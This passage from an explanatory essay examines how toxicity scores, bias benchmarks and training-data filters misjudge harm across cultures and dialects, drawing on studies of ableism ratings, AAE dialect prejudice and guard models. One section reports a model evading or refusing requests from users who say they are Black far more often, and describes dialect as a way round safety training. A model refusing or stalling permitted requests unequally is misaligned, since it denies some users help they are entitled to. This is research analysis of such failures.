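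The human and model scales may also have differed. The models used 0 to 10, while the sample question in the appendix runs from 1 to 10. But the methods section describes an 11-point scale, and one American mean was 0.67, which would be impossible if 1 were the lowest rating. If people did use 1 to 10, converting their ratings to the models' scale would lower both human averages by 0.3 to 0.4 points and make the American models look even harsher.

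### How can the more tolerant group give higher ratings?

Phutane and Vashistha describe Indian participants as more tolerant of ableist comments, yet these participants gave higher average ratings than Americans. This is because their tolerance applied only to particular kinds of comment.

| Comment | Indian participants: ableism | US participants: ableism |
|---|---|---|
| "It's amazing how positive you are!" | 1.63 | 5.28 |
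| A remark calling someone with ADHD a superhero | 2.40 | 6.89 |
| "But you're so young to be on all this medication!" | 3.30 | 7.04 |
| "I attended a charity for your disability once, it was very motivating" | 2.80 | 5.78 |
| "All people with disabilities are defective" | 9.56 | 9.11 |
| "Are you sure your partner loves you?" | 8.13 | 0.67 |

American participants found the praise patronising, while Indian participants mostly heard encouragement or concern. The question about a partner produced the opposite result. Americans called it rude but said it could apply to anyone, while Indian participants said it could make disabled people wonder whether their partner stayed out of pity.

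The averages hide this reversal. Across the 85 ableist comments, the Indian mean was 0.50 points higher. If the first four comments in the table were all among the 85, Indian ratings for those four fell short of the American ones by a total of 14.9 points. Indian ratings of the remaining 81 must then have been higher by an average of

$$\frac{85\times 0.50+14.9}{81}\approx 0.71$$

Part of that difference may reflect how people use rating scales, since Indian participants also gave higher ratings to the comments that weren't ableist. But a habit of choosing higher numbers couldn't explain why they rated the praise so much lower. Only three to five people were supposed to rate each comment, so the figures for single comments are rough.

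### Intention, relationship and resilience

Many Indian participants judged a comment by what the speaker meant. They took "lose some weight and I bet that pain and weakness will subside" as health advice, and one argued that the speaker wasn't trying to demean anyone. Some thought certain comments might be tolerable in private but not on social media.

They also answered insults by asserting their own strength. One participant reinterpreted "I would kill myself if I was disabled like you" as a compliment to disabled people, who had faced the same difficulties and survived. Many wanted to educate the speaker, for instance by citing India's disability rights law or suggesting kinder wording. If a platform removes the comment, they may lose the chance to reply.

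Hindi grammar partly shows the relationship between speakers, who address a close friend as *tū* and a stranger as *āp*. Participants found the question about better glasses toxic in formal Hindi, but in casual Hindi they heard a friend asking out of concern. Overall, they rated casual Hindi slightly less toxic, but the evidence is borderline. Judging by the published test statistic, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. Of the eight models, Krutrim, Llama and Claude rated casual Hindi significantly more toxic than formal Hindi. Gemini and Airavata rated it significantly less toxic, the same direction as the participants' ratings.

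All four American models rated the comments less toxic in Hindi than in English, while the Indian participants' ratings did not change significantly. On average, these models rated the toxicity of "What is wrong with you?" at 8.32 in English but 3.17 in Hindi, so a platform with a threshold of 5 would flag only the English version. Part of that gap could come from the translation, because the Hindi uses *pareshaani*, a milder word meaning trouble or worry. According to the abstract, all the models were more tolerant in Hindi, but the detailed results show no significant difference for Nanda.

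Telling the models to consider India significantly changed only Nanda's ratings. All the American models are now several generations old, so newer ones might respond differently.

### Whose concepts are missing?

Critics often call such failures epistemic injustice. The editorial *Artificial intelligence and social equities* describes epistemic justice as "the fairness with which different groups' knowledge and testimony are credited". The philosopher Miranda Fricker, whose 2007 book popularized the term "epistemic injustice", distinguished two forms of it.

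Testimonial injustice occurs when a listener believes someone less because of prejudice against them. A moderator could commit it by trusting a low toxicity score over a Dalit user's complaint because of prejudice against Dalits, the people at the bottom of the caste hierarchy. The score alone isn't an example, because the classifier doesn't judge whether anyone is telling the truth. Shahid and Vashistha's interviews don't establish that testimonial injustice occurred in Bangladesh, since participants didn't know why Facebook had rejected their reports.

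Hermeneutical injustice occurs when a group has been shut out of shaping a society's shared concepts, so its members can't make their experience understood. Fricker's best-known example is sexual harassment before people had a name for it. Hermeneutical injustice fits the treatment of caste better. If developers and annotators have no concept of a caste slur, they can't include one in their definition or recognise one in a post. The privileged backgrounds of Indian engineers would help explain why the concept is missing.

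Unlike the people in the harassment example, Dalits already have words for what happens to them, but more powerful people don't fully understand it. Later philosophers, including Gaile Pohlhaus and Kristie Dotson, describe cases in which powerful people keep using inadequate concepts even though better ones are available. Their accounts involve some wilful ignorance, which an error rate can't prove.

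Phutane and Vashistha run into a related difficulty because they treat Indian participants' ratings as the "ground truth" for judging the models, but also say that these participants overlooked the infantilising tone of some praise. Either the praise was harmless to the participants or their ratings aren't always the truth.

### Facts and values

More data could settle some of these disputes but not others.

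| Claim | Kind | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled people in India and the US judge the same comments differently | Empirical | More raters per comment, recruited in similar ways |
| American models share American participants' judgements | Empirical | A comparison of each model with each group, comment by comment |
| Members of a targeted group notice harms that outsiders miss | Empirical | Both groups labelling the same texts, plus evidence of the effects |
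| The targeted group's judgement should prevail when the two disagree | Philosophical | Arguments about authority and who bears the cost of errors |
| Harm consists in damage to relationships | Philosophical | Arguments about what persons are and what they owe each other |
| A community owns its language | Philosophical and legal | Arguments about property and consent |

Average ableism ratings weaken the claim that the models share American judgements, because all four American models were closer to the Indian participants, who gave the higher ratings. The evidence for an American bias comes from particular comments and from the models' explanations. Claude and GPT-4o called the charity remark "inspiration porn", a term for using disabled people's lives to inspire others. Indian participants rarely explained ableism in those terms.

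### One standard or many?

Even if every empirical claim in the table were true, people could still disagree about which standard to apply. Some critics object that "Western" and "non-Western" are too crude to be useful categories. Kwak and Stefflbauer, in *Making the Case for Abeba Birhane’s Work*, point to relational theories of responsibility within European and North American philosophy. Birhane also draws on European thinkers, including the Russian philosopher Mikhail Bakhtin. The cross-country surveys found far more disagreement within countries than between them.

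Mukherjee and colleagues, introducing a special issue of the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, reply that a broad label can still be useful. They use "Global Majority" for people in a similar position relative to the companies that govern platforms, and say that it doesn't imply shared experience. The label works for describing who lacks power over the rules, but it gives no reason to expect a Quechua speaker and a Bangladeshi student to agree on whether a remark is insulting.

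A more serious worry is that local standards can silence women and minorities. Facebook left up a poem inciting violence against LGBTQ people after one of the Bangladeshi participants reported it. Another participant described group administrators who mocked and expelled a Hindu for commenting on Muslim marriage rules. Political activists suspected opponents of using the reporting system to get their posts removed. Shahid and Vashistha also warn that when platforms recruit local moderators from government agencies and existing elites, dissidents can face a crackdown.

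Global rules don't reliably protect these groups either. The Digital Rights Foundation's *One Size Fits All* (2026) argues that uniform moderation fails women in the Global South. To address the worry about local majorities, Birhane proposes starting with the people most at risk, who may be a minority within a minority. Someone still has to decide who those people are, and opposing sides could both claim that the platform is silencing them. In Bangladesh, one Muslim participant thought it was Islamophobic of Facebook to remove his post about respect for the Quran, while secular participants complained that Facebook removed fair criticism of Islam.

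Human rights law offers a standard that doesn't depend on who holds power locally. It gives everyone a right to free expression and protection from incitement, even where most people would deny these to gay people or religious minorities. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Content Moderation in the Global South* (2025) finds that a uniform policy also helps platforms resist outside interference, but that both global and local approaches have limitations.

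Accepting universal rights doesn't require accepting the assumptions behind a toxicity score. The United Nations' 2012 Rabat Plan of Action, a guide to deciding when speech amounts to incitement, lists six factors to consider: context, speaker, intent, content, reach and likelihood of harm. Only content is mainly about the words. A universal principle can also vary in its application. "Don't demean strangers" could hold everywhere, although calling a stranger *tū*, an informal "you", can demean them only where people speak a language that distinguishes informal from respectful forms of "you".

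Phutane and Vashistha say that no single moral framework can decide what is offensive in every culture, but they also hope their work will support global standards for recognising ableism. The claim and the hope are compatible if a global standard specifies whom to ask and leaves some of the answers open. Their data can't show that every answer is local, because people can disagree even when one side is right. Praising someone for being "positive" might be patronising in both countries, kind in both, or different in its effects from one to the other. Birhane rejects relativism but objects to treating any definition of fairness as final.

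Moderators can't seek consensus on every post, however, because a threat left up during a long discussion may do harm before anyone decides. In an interview that the Berkman Klein Center (2020) summarised, Mhlambi said that a process that seeks fairness and consensus will always be slow, and that this is fine, but he was talking about building AI.

Blackwell (2025), in *Content Moderation Futures*, found the same tension in workshops with 33 people who work on moderation, who wanted it to be both consistent and sensitive to context. Blackwell concludes that the search for universal rules leads to vague, Western-centred policies. Part of the problem is that companies chose to grow so large and invest so little in safety. A platform could still take time to consult people about its rules, then apply them quickly. Quick decisions will sometimes be wrong, so users need a way to challenge them,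 which is hard when a platform doesn't say what it removed. One Bangladeshi participant had to search his activity log and guess from the date and time which post Facebook had objected to.

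## Which harms do toxicity scores and bias benchmarks miss?

Some harms involve no message that would be offensive by any country's standards. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) describes two broad kinds of harm that language systems can do. A system does representational harm when it portrays a social group less favourably than others, demeans the group or fails to recognise that it exists. It does allocative harm when it unfairly distributes resources or opportunities, such as loans or jobs. A third kind, structural harm, is disadvantage that comes from institutions or from patterns across many decisions. A toxicity score can detect open insults, which are one form of representational harm, but it cannot detect most of the rest.

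### Two hundred polite letters

Suppose a language model writes reference letters for 100 men and 100 women with equally good records. Every letter is warm and scores about 0.02 for toxicity. The letters call 60 of the men leaders but only 30 of the women.

This problem shows up only when someone sorts the letters by gender and counts how many call the person a leader. One letter isn't enough to reveal it, because a woman whose letter praises her patience has no reason to complain, and 40 of the men weren't called leaders either. Comparing the two groups' average toxicity scores wouldn't help, because both are 0.02.

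The auditor also needs enough letters. If the model treated men and women alike, the gap between two groups of 100 would typically differ from zero by about

$$\sqrt{0.45\times 0.55\times\left(\frac{1}{100}+\frac{1}{100}\right)}\approx 0.07$$

The actual gap of 0.30 is more than four times the gap that chance would typically produce, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. With ten letters per group, chance would typically produce a gap of 0.22, so a result of 60% against 30% could easily be luck.

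The letters cause representational harm as soon as the model writes them. They also cause allocative harm if employers rely on them to choose managers.

Evidence from real models is mixed. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) describes a 2023 study by Wan and others in which ChatGPT and another model, Alpaca, wrote reference letters that often called women "kind" and men "expert". In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a model wrote essays about people based on their biographies. With a neutral prompt, on average 61% of the sentences about men and 59% of those about women used agentic language, which presents someone as assertive or ambitious. With 400 essays per group, chance could explain that difference. With a prompt containing gender-biased cues, the figures were 63% for men and 29% for women. A test that used only neutral prompts would have missed this larger gap.

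*Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found no broad gender difference in agentic language in German résumés written by models. But *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that models wrote more politely and emotionally when trying to persuade women, and more directly when trying to persuade men. Extra politeness would, if anything, lower a toxicity score.

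Polite text can also affect who gets a job. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), models acting as recruiters scored women 0.82 points lower when the job advert used agentic rather than cooperative language. Men's scores fell by 0.26 points, which could be due to chance.

### Judging people by their dialect

A model can also treat people differently because of how they write, even when it never mentions their race. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They put a tweet into a sentence such as "a person who says [tweet] tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with a particular adjective. They did this for 2,019 AAE tweets and their standard English translations. An adjective *x* is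 associated with AAE if this average is above zero:

$$q(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(x\mid \text{AAE tweet}_i)}{P(x\mid \text{standard version}_i)}$$

In the three older models, the five adjectives most strongly associated with AAE included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". Americans had chosen the same three for African Americans in studies from 1933 and 1951. The strongest associations in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all positive, such as "brilliant", when the researchers asked directly about African Americans, but all negative when the models were given only AAE text.

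The researchers then replaced the adjectives with occupations. The models associated AAE least with jobs such as professor, psychologist and economist, and most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard. An occupation's association with AAE accounted for about 19% of the variation in occupational prestige.

The models judged hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was a text written by the defendant. They favoured conviction in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English (AAE) and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they preferred a death sentence to life imprisonment in 27.7% of the AAE cases and 22.8% of the standard English cases.

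Some of these results come from unpaired tweets, which could differ in content as well as dialect, although Hofmann and colleagues report consistent results from paired and unpaired tweets. They also tested Appalachian English and text with errors, and concluded that a general bias against dialects or mistakes couldn't explain the stereotypes. No court decides cases from a single tweet, so the percentages can't predict how many defendants a real system would affect. The results do show a bias that a toxicity score can't detect, because neither "cook" nor "convicted" is toxic.

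### Stating an identity or sounding like one

Kondapally and colleagues also tried telling the models which dialect each tweet was in. These labels increased bias in two of the three models when they compared two tweets, but reduced it in two of the three when they rated one tweet at a time.

Kondapally and colleagues say this contradicts Hofmann and colleagues, whose models were more favourable when race was explicit. But Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans in general, while Kondapally and colleagues named the dialect of a tweet given to the model. A model could describe a group favourably and still penalise its members' writing.

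Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared how a user's stated identity and dialect affect a model's responses. They asked two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, to complete about 2,200 sentences from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. Some requests began with a stated identity ("I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive"), and others were in African American English ("Yo, I'ma need some help wif this"). Qwen never refused, but Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse users who claimed to be Black than those who claimed to be white.

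In Haq and Saldías's data, most of the apparent benefit of dialect seems to have come from leaving out the user's self-description. They conclude instead that dialect works as a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safety training. Of the 1,743 responses they classed as refusals, only 38 declined on policy grounds. The rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. Users who said they were Black received 630 evasions, compared with 116 for users writing in AAE and 95 for users writing in standard English with no self-description. AAE therefore did slightly worse than standard English, and only Singaporean English, with 16 evasions, did better.

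They also found that answers to AAE requests were slightly more negative in tone, which they treat as a loss of protection. In one example, the models were vague about a politician's "legal trouble" when users stated a minority identity, but told dialect users that he had gone to prison. The blunter answer may be more useful. The unequal evasions are a clearer harm, but a toxicity score would rate an evasive reply such as "please provide the full prompt" as harmless.

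### What has changed in newer models?

Developers have reduced the prejudice that is easiest to see. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on people's ratings of its answers. On a favourability scale from −2 to 2, the adjectives the models associated with African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05. The adjectives they associated with African American English (AAE) rose from −1.15 to −1.03, a change small enough to be due to chance. Larger models also showed less open prejudice than smaller ones, but more prejudice against the dialect.

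Törnberg found a similar split in 19 newer models, which favoured job applicants with Black names but penalised applicants who wrote in AAE. The models also favoured applicants with Arab names, by 7.6 percentage points on average. Names still had small effects on other judgements, and 18 of the 19 models rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined.

The effects of dialect were much larger. On average, the models called AAE texts professional in tone 77 points less often than standard English ones. That could partly reflect a convention about what people write at work. But 16 of the 19 models also rated AAE writers as less intelligent, with an average gap of 18 points across all 19, and it is harder to find an innocent explanation for that. The two studies used different tests, so they can't show whether dialect prejudice has shrunk since 2024, only that it hasn't disappeared.

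Models can also erase a dialect without insulting anyone. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* includes a test that begins with the text "But I ain't doing no dishes". Five of six open models preferred the continuation "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". A writing assistant with this preference would replace its user's dialect with standard English. The paper cites research in which Black users found such corrections hurtful.

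### When many decisions add up

In housing, courteous decisions can add up to structural harm. Abdullah and Orji review American studies in which landlords seldom turned Black renters away outright but told them about fewer homes and gave them less information. For a 1999 study, Purnell, Idsardi and Baugh had one person phone the same landlords in three dialects. In mostly white areas, the caller got far fewer appointments when speaking AAE or Chicano English than standard English, though a transcript of any one call might contain nothing rude.

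Automation could make such a pattern harder to escape. Suppose ten landlords each independently reject half of all applicants. An applicant's chance of rejection by all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If all ten use the same model and follow its output, the chance is 50%. Each landlord still rejects half of the applicants, but all ten now reject the same people. If the model penalises a dialect, most of those people may come from one community.

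Abdullah and Orji's own experiment used adjectives describing a good or bad tenant, neighbour or roommate. Standard Nigerian English did better than standard American English for tenants but worse as the relationship became more personal, while Nigerian Pidgin did worst overall. Abdullah and Orji suggest that a variety's prestige matters as well as its speakers' race. The experiment measured associations between words, and none of the studies above tests whether a model's judgements affect who gets a home or a job. The evidence that language models cause structural harm is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they have biases that could cause it.

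### Harmful acts in ordinary words

Harm can also build up over many messages to one person. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* gives the example of secret chats, which could come from a groomer or a sibling. It connects this example to a 2016 study by Lorenzo-Dus, Izura and Pérez-Tattam of 24 chat logs between convicted groomers and adults posing as children. The groomers built trust through praise and small talk, isolated their targets, tested how far they would comply and introduced sexual topics. Most of these tactics need no words that a filter would recognise, so the average or highest toxicity score in a long conversation might show no sign of grooming.

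The paper proposes that systems look for acts, such as asking for secrecy, demanding payment or cutting someone off from friends. People do these things in every language, so the researchers predict that such a system would work more evenly across languages. Nobody has tested this for grooming, coercion or scams, and the researchers know of no public dataset that pairs harmful and harmless uses of the same message for these harms. Detecting the act also wouldn't be enough in their own example, because the sibling asks for secrecy too.

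### How a stereotype test works

Bias benchmarks, fixed sets of tests for whether a model treats groups differently, are meant to catch some of what toxicity scores miss. A typical one shows the model two versions of a text and checks which it finds more likely. After "He is Arab", for instance, the model might compare "He is likely a terrorist" with "He is likely a pacifist". The benchmark then reports

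$$\text{score}=100\times\frac{\text{pairs where the model prefers the stereotype}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

StereoSet, which *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) calls widely used, usually changes what the text says about a group and adds a meaningless option to check the model's grasp of language. The benchmark introduced in *CrowS-Pairs* (2020) changes the group instead. On both benchmarks, an ideal model is supposed to get a stereotype score of 50.

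In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) examined these two benchmarks and two others, WinoBias and Winogender, which test whether a system links "he" and "she" to stereotypical jobs. They checked samples of about 100 tests for faults. Some faults were basic, such as typos or changing several words at once, while others meant the test didn't capture a stereotype at all.

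| Benchmark | Tests with no faults | Tests with no faults or only basic ones |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, within a sentence | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, next sentence | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias | 22–38% | 28–48% |
| Winogender | 58% | 59% |

The paper's title comes from a StereoSet test labelled as being about race. The test begins "I really like Norweigan salmon" and checks whether a model rates an exchange student as more likely to be a star of art and drama or of football. Another pair of sentences differs only in whether "we" need to save or kill the children of Ethiopia. By the benchmark's logic, an unbiased model would rate both sentences as equally likely.

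Even with perfect pairs, the target score of 50 can hide bias. If half the pairs concern Muslims and half concern Jews, a model that always prefers the stereotype about Muslims and never the one about Jews scores exactly 50. The score also gives a mild stereotype the same weight as a vicious one, and doesn't measure whether the model would ever write either sentence in a pair.

The CrowS-Pairs paper had called its benchmark substantially more reliable than StereoSet because crowd workers validated 80% of its sampled examples, compared with 62% of StereoSet's. The later audit found faults in nearly all the sampled tests from both. The audit's figures depend on its authors' judgement of what a good test is, but even if five times as many tests were sound as they found, most of the tests in these two benchmarks would still be faulty.

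### American categories in India

CrowS-Pairs covers historically disadvantaged groups in the United States, and StereoSet covers gender, race, profession and religion. Neither has a category for caste. *Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP* (Bhatt, Dev and colleagues, 2022) examines what such tests miss in India, where people also face prejudice based on caste and home region.

Researchers changed the group named in ordinary sentences, such as "Gujarati people love food", and scored each version with a popular classifier that rates how positive a text is. The scores fell for "Dalit", for "OBC" (an official term for disadvantaged castes) and for people from Mizoram, in the north-east, but rose for people from Rajasthan. Among religious terms, the scores fell for "Muslim" but also for "Hindu", the majority religion, so they didn't simply follow India's social hierarchy.

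The choice of names in a bias test can change its result. Bhatt and colleagues compared two language models, one trained on more Indian text than the other, by counting how many words each associated with men's or women's names. The model with more Indian training appeared less biased when the test used American names, but testing with Indian names showed that it had learned more gender stereotypes about them.

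Adding the missing categories is difficult. The researchers had six Indian annotators identify stereotypes about regions and religions, such as the association of Biharis with manual labour. The same approach gave unreliable results for caste, possibly because the annotators weren't familiar enough with the lives of marginalised castes. The researchers recommend that affected communities help build such tests.

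### What does "bias" mean?

Some of these faults start before anyone writes a test. In their 2020 survey of 146 papers on bias in language technology, Blodgett and colleagues found that many didn't explain which behaviour was harmful, to whom or why. Researchers used "racial bias" for both unpleasant associations with African American names and high toxicity scores on AAE. The first concerns how a system portrays people and the second how it treats what they write, so a model could improve on one and get worse on the other.

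Thirty of the papers gave allocative harm as a reason for their work, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Many others measured stereotypes and assumed these would eventually affect decisions such as hiring. Later work, including the study by Hofmann and colleagues, has tested decisions more directly, though most of those decisions were hypothetical. Blodgett and colleagues also argue that representational harm matters even if nobody loses a job over it, because demeaning portrayals help keep groups in a lower social position.

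### When is a narrow measure at fault?

Defenders of toxicity scores can fairly reply that no single number should cover all these harms, and that Jigsaw built Perspective to sort comments, not to audit reference letters. If a toxicity score rose whenever letters about women left out the word "leader", it would be a worse measure of rudeness. Separate measures are easier to interpret, because someone who saw a combined score of 0.4 couldn't tell which problem had raised it. A forum that needs help finding insults can reasonably use a tool that finds only insults.

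But the reply covers only harms outside the score's definition. It doesn't justify a toxicity score that labels harmless AAE as toxic, or a hate detector that misses hateful posts because they contain no slur.

People who report a toxicity score are at fault when they claim more than it measures. Suppose a developer tests a model on 10,000 prompts and 20 of its answers score above 0.5. The developer can accurately report that the classifier flagged 0.2% of the answers. Calling the model "safe" would be misleading, even if it also scored 50 on StereoSet, because neither test checks whether the model favours men in references, penalises a dialect in hiring or helps a groomer write friendly messages.

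The makers of a measure share the blame if they encourage people to use it as proof that a model is unbiased. Bhatt and colleagues asked people not to use their data this way. Hofmann and colleagues warn that developers and users may mistake a fall in open prejudice for a solution to racism in language models. The defence that a score is merely narrow is weakest when developers use the score to choose training text, because the score can then exclude some groups' writing and itself cause representational harm.

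## What happens when the score selects training data and grades models?

Suppose a woman writes a harmless blog post in AAE, and a classifier gives it a high toxicity score. On a forum, the mistake might get that one post removed. If a developer uses the same classifier to choose training text for a language model, it filters out her post and others like it, so the model writes less AAE and understands it less well. When the developer tests the model with the classifier, answers that aren't in AAE get better scores, so the model appears to improve by writing less AAE.

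Researchers have tested these steps separately, mostly on models that are small by today's standards.

### Which pages disappear?

The best-documented loss of training data came from a word list rather than a toxicity score. C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a collection of English web pages from April 2019 that developers have used to train several language models. Its makers dropped every page containing a word from a list originally meant to keep "bad" words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared the collection with and without this filter. The list removed about 30 million of 395 million pages. Only 31% of the removed pages they sampled were largely sexual, and others dealt with medicine, law or politics.

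Dodge and colleagues also ran the dialect detector from the earlier tweet studies and found that the list had removed 42% of the pages classed as AAE and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classed as white-aligned English.

These rates are rough because the detector works poorly on web pages. For *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), three AAE speakers checked C4 pages that the detector had classed as AAE. They found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the pages, and in only 23% of those the detector had rated at least 90% likely to be AAE. Many of the pages without these features were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The blocklist's removal rate for real AAE could therefore be higher or lower than 42%.

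Deas and colleagues also tested 16 newer filters, which developers use to select pages by language, toxicity or quality. Thirteen were more likely to remove AAE pages than white-aligned ones. But filters aren't the main reason that training data contains so little AAE. Even before the word list, only 0.11% of C4's pages were classed as AAE, and the list reduced this to 0.07%.

### Filtering at three thresholds

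In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tested filtering by toxicity score. They scored C4 with Perspective, removed every page above a threshold and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the rest. They then had each model continue prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, 25 times per prompt. The last two columns show how often at least one of the 25 continuations scored above 0.5.

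| Training data | Pages kept | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | 100% | 44% | 87% |
| Scores up to 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% |
| Scores up to 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% |
| Scores up to 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% |
| All of C4, with a filter on the outputs | 100% | 5% | 31% |

Filtering the training data lowered the model's toxicity scores, but the strictest filter discarded 78% of C4's pages, even though only 0.6% scored 0.5 or higher. The resulting model predicted text about as well as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered data. Checking the outputs of a model trained on the full dataset lowered the scores more than filtering the training data did.

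Human raters, at least three for each of 300 continuations per model, also found the filtered models less toxic, so the benefit was not just an effect of the scoring. But after the strongest measures, they judged most of the continuations that still scored above 0.75 to be harmless. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the strictest model's continuations that scored above 0.5.

This is expected when a model improves and the classifier doesn't. Suppose a model writes 10,000 answers, 500 of them toxic, and a classifier flags 80% of toxic answers and 1% of harmless ones. It flags 400 toxic answers and 95 harmless ones, so 81% of its flags are right. If filtering cuts the toxic answers to 20 of 10,000, the classifier flags 16 of them and about 100 harmless ones, so only 14% of its flags are right. A developer who keeps lowering the score after that will mostly remove harmless answers.

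### What the filtered models lost

Welbl and colleagues measured how well each model predicted different kinds of text. At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next piece (a word or part of one) a probability. Its loss on a text of *n* pieces is

$$\text{loss}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

where *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. Even the unfiltered model had a loss of 5.53 on AAE tweets and 4.77 on white-aligned ones. Since *e* to the power of 0.76 is about 2.1, it typically gave the next piece of an AAE tweet less than half the probability it gave the next piece of a white-aligned tweet.

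Filtering the training data raised the loss for both dialects, but more for African American English (AAE). It also created new gaps. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about actresses and male actors equally well, while the filtered models did worse on those about actresses. Among the ethnic groups tested, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best.

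The researchers also used AAE tweets as prompts. For the unfiltered model, at least one continuation scored above 0.5 for 72% of AAE prompts and 59% of white-aligned ones. After the strictest filtering, the figures were 22% and 14%. Human raters, scoring toxicity from 0 to 1, saw no such difference between the two groups. Their average ratings were 0.11 for AAE and 0.10 for white-aligned prompts before filtering, and 0.02 and 0.04 afterwards. With only 100 continuations in each group, the differences in the human ratings are well within the margin of error.

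Small changes in loss can also hide a large bias, as Welbl and colleagues point out. Suppose a filter on a model's outputs lets every text through with a probability of at least *ε*. The filtered model is then at least *ε* times as likely as the original to produce any given text, so its loss can rise by no more than

$$-\frac{1}{n}\ln\varepsilon$$

If the filter blocked 99% of texts that mention actresses, *ε* would be 0.01. The model would almost never mention an actress, but its loss on a text of 100 pieces would rise by at most 0.046, a barely noticeable change.

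### Detoxifying a finished model

Classifier errors can also affect a model after its main training. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested four ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. One continued its training on non-toxic comments, and the others steered or selected its output. All four relied on comments that people had labeled for Jigsaw.

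The paper reports perplexity, which is *e* to the power of the loss, so higher is worse. One steering method, PPLM, multiplied the model's perplexity by 2.1 on harmless white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities, such as "gay" or "Muslim". With another method, GeDi, stronger steering widened the gap between dialects. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English before any steering, and almost 400 times as high at the strongest setting.

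Crowd workers also noticed the difference when they compared the detoxified models' continuations with those of the original GPT-2. Quality fell more for AAE prompts, especially in how well the continuations stayed on topic. Given the start of an AAE tweet about confronting a disrespectful man, the GeDi version continued, "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

Xu and colleagues blame labels that associate AAE and identity words with toxicity. That probably explains much of the gap, but the methods were also trained on news-site comments and tested on tweets. Some of the gap may arise because AAE tweets resemble those comments less than white-aligned tweets do.

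### Newer filters and guard models

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four training-data filters and three guard models on sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The table shows how often each system flagged sentences that mentioned transgender or cisgender people.

| System | Cisgender mentions | Transgender mentions |
|---|---|---|
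| Word list used for C4 | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge (guard model) | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 43.6% | 68.3% |
| Toxicity classifier used for the Dolma corpus | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| List of slurs | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| HateBERT (abuse classifier) | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The first four systems, the word list and the guard models, flagged transgender mentions 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as cisgender ones. The two classifiers did not, so this is evidence against those four systems, not against toxicity scores in general.

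It is also weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. The researchers say these rates cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so we can learn little from them about ordinary text. The guard models flagged only about 1.5% to 4% of the sentences that no filter had flagged. The description of the main sample also can't be quite right. If every sentence in it had been flagged by at least one filter, the four filters' rates would add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender mentions they add up to 77%.

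Like the 2019 comparisons of unlabelled tweets, the study didn't match sentences by content. Some of the sentences that mention transgender people may come from pornographic sites.

Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decided which ones they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of the text that filters had flagged and 91.3% of the text that guard models had flagged. One sentence they would have kept describes how audiences in the early 1970s received a Black woman who sang about sex.

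Those percentages don't apply to flagged text in general, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The students also weighed the harm of keeping a text against the harm of losing it, so they could choose to keep a text they considered harmful. Guard models usually check conversations with chatbots, where a sentence about disabling antivirus software might call for a different verdict.

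The strangest results were for sentences that mentioned Central American people or countries. The C4 word list flagged 99.3% of them, Qwen3Guard 98.7% and Llama Guard 95.9%, but the Dolma classifier flagged only 8.1%. The word list consists mainly of sexual terms, which are unlikely to appear in nearly all writing about Guatemala or Panama. More likely, many of the sentences came from a few adult sites that repeat the same text.

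The paper reports neither a sentence count for the region nor a check for repeated pages, so this explanation is a guess. The list of slurs flagged 0.2% of the region's sentences, so there must have been at least 400, because one flagged sentence out of fewer would round to more than 0.2%. But we could learn almost nothing about Central America from 400 near-copies of one advertisement. Until someone looks at the pages, the result shouldn't count as evidence of bias against the region.

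### Why does a shared error become invisible?

Evaluation is circular when the system that grades a model also helped shape it. Hartmann and colleagues describe how researchers used Perspective's scores to label data for new classifiers and for methods of steering language models, then graded the results with Perspective or benchmarks based on it.

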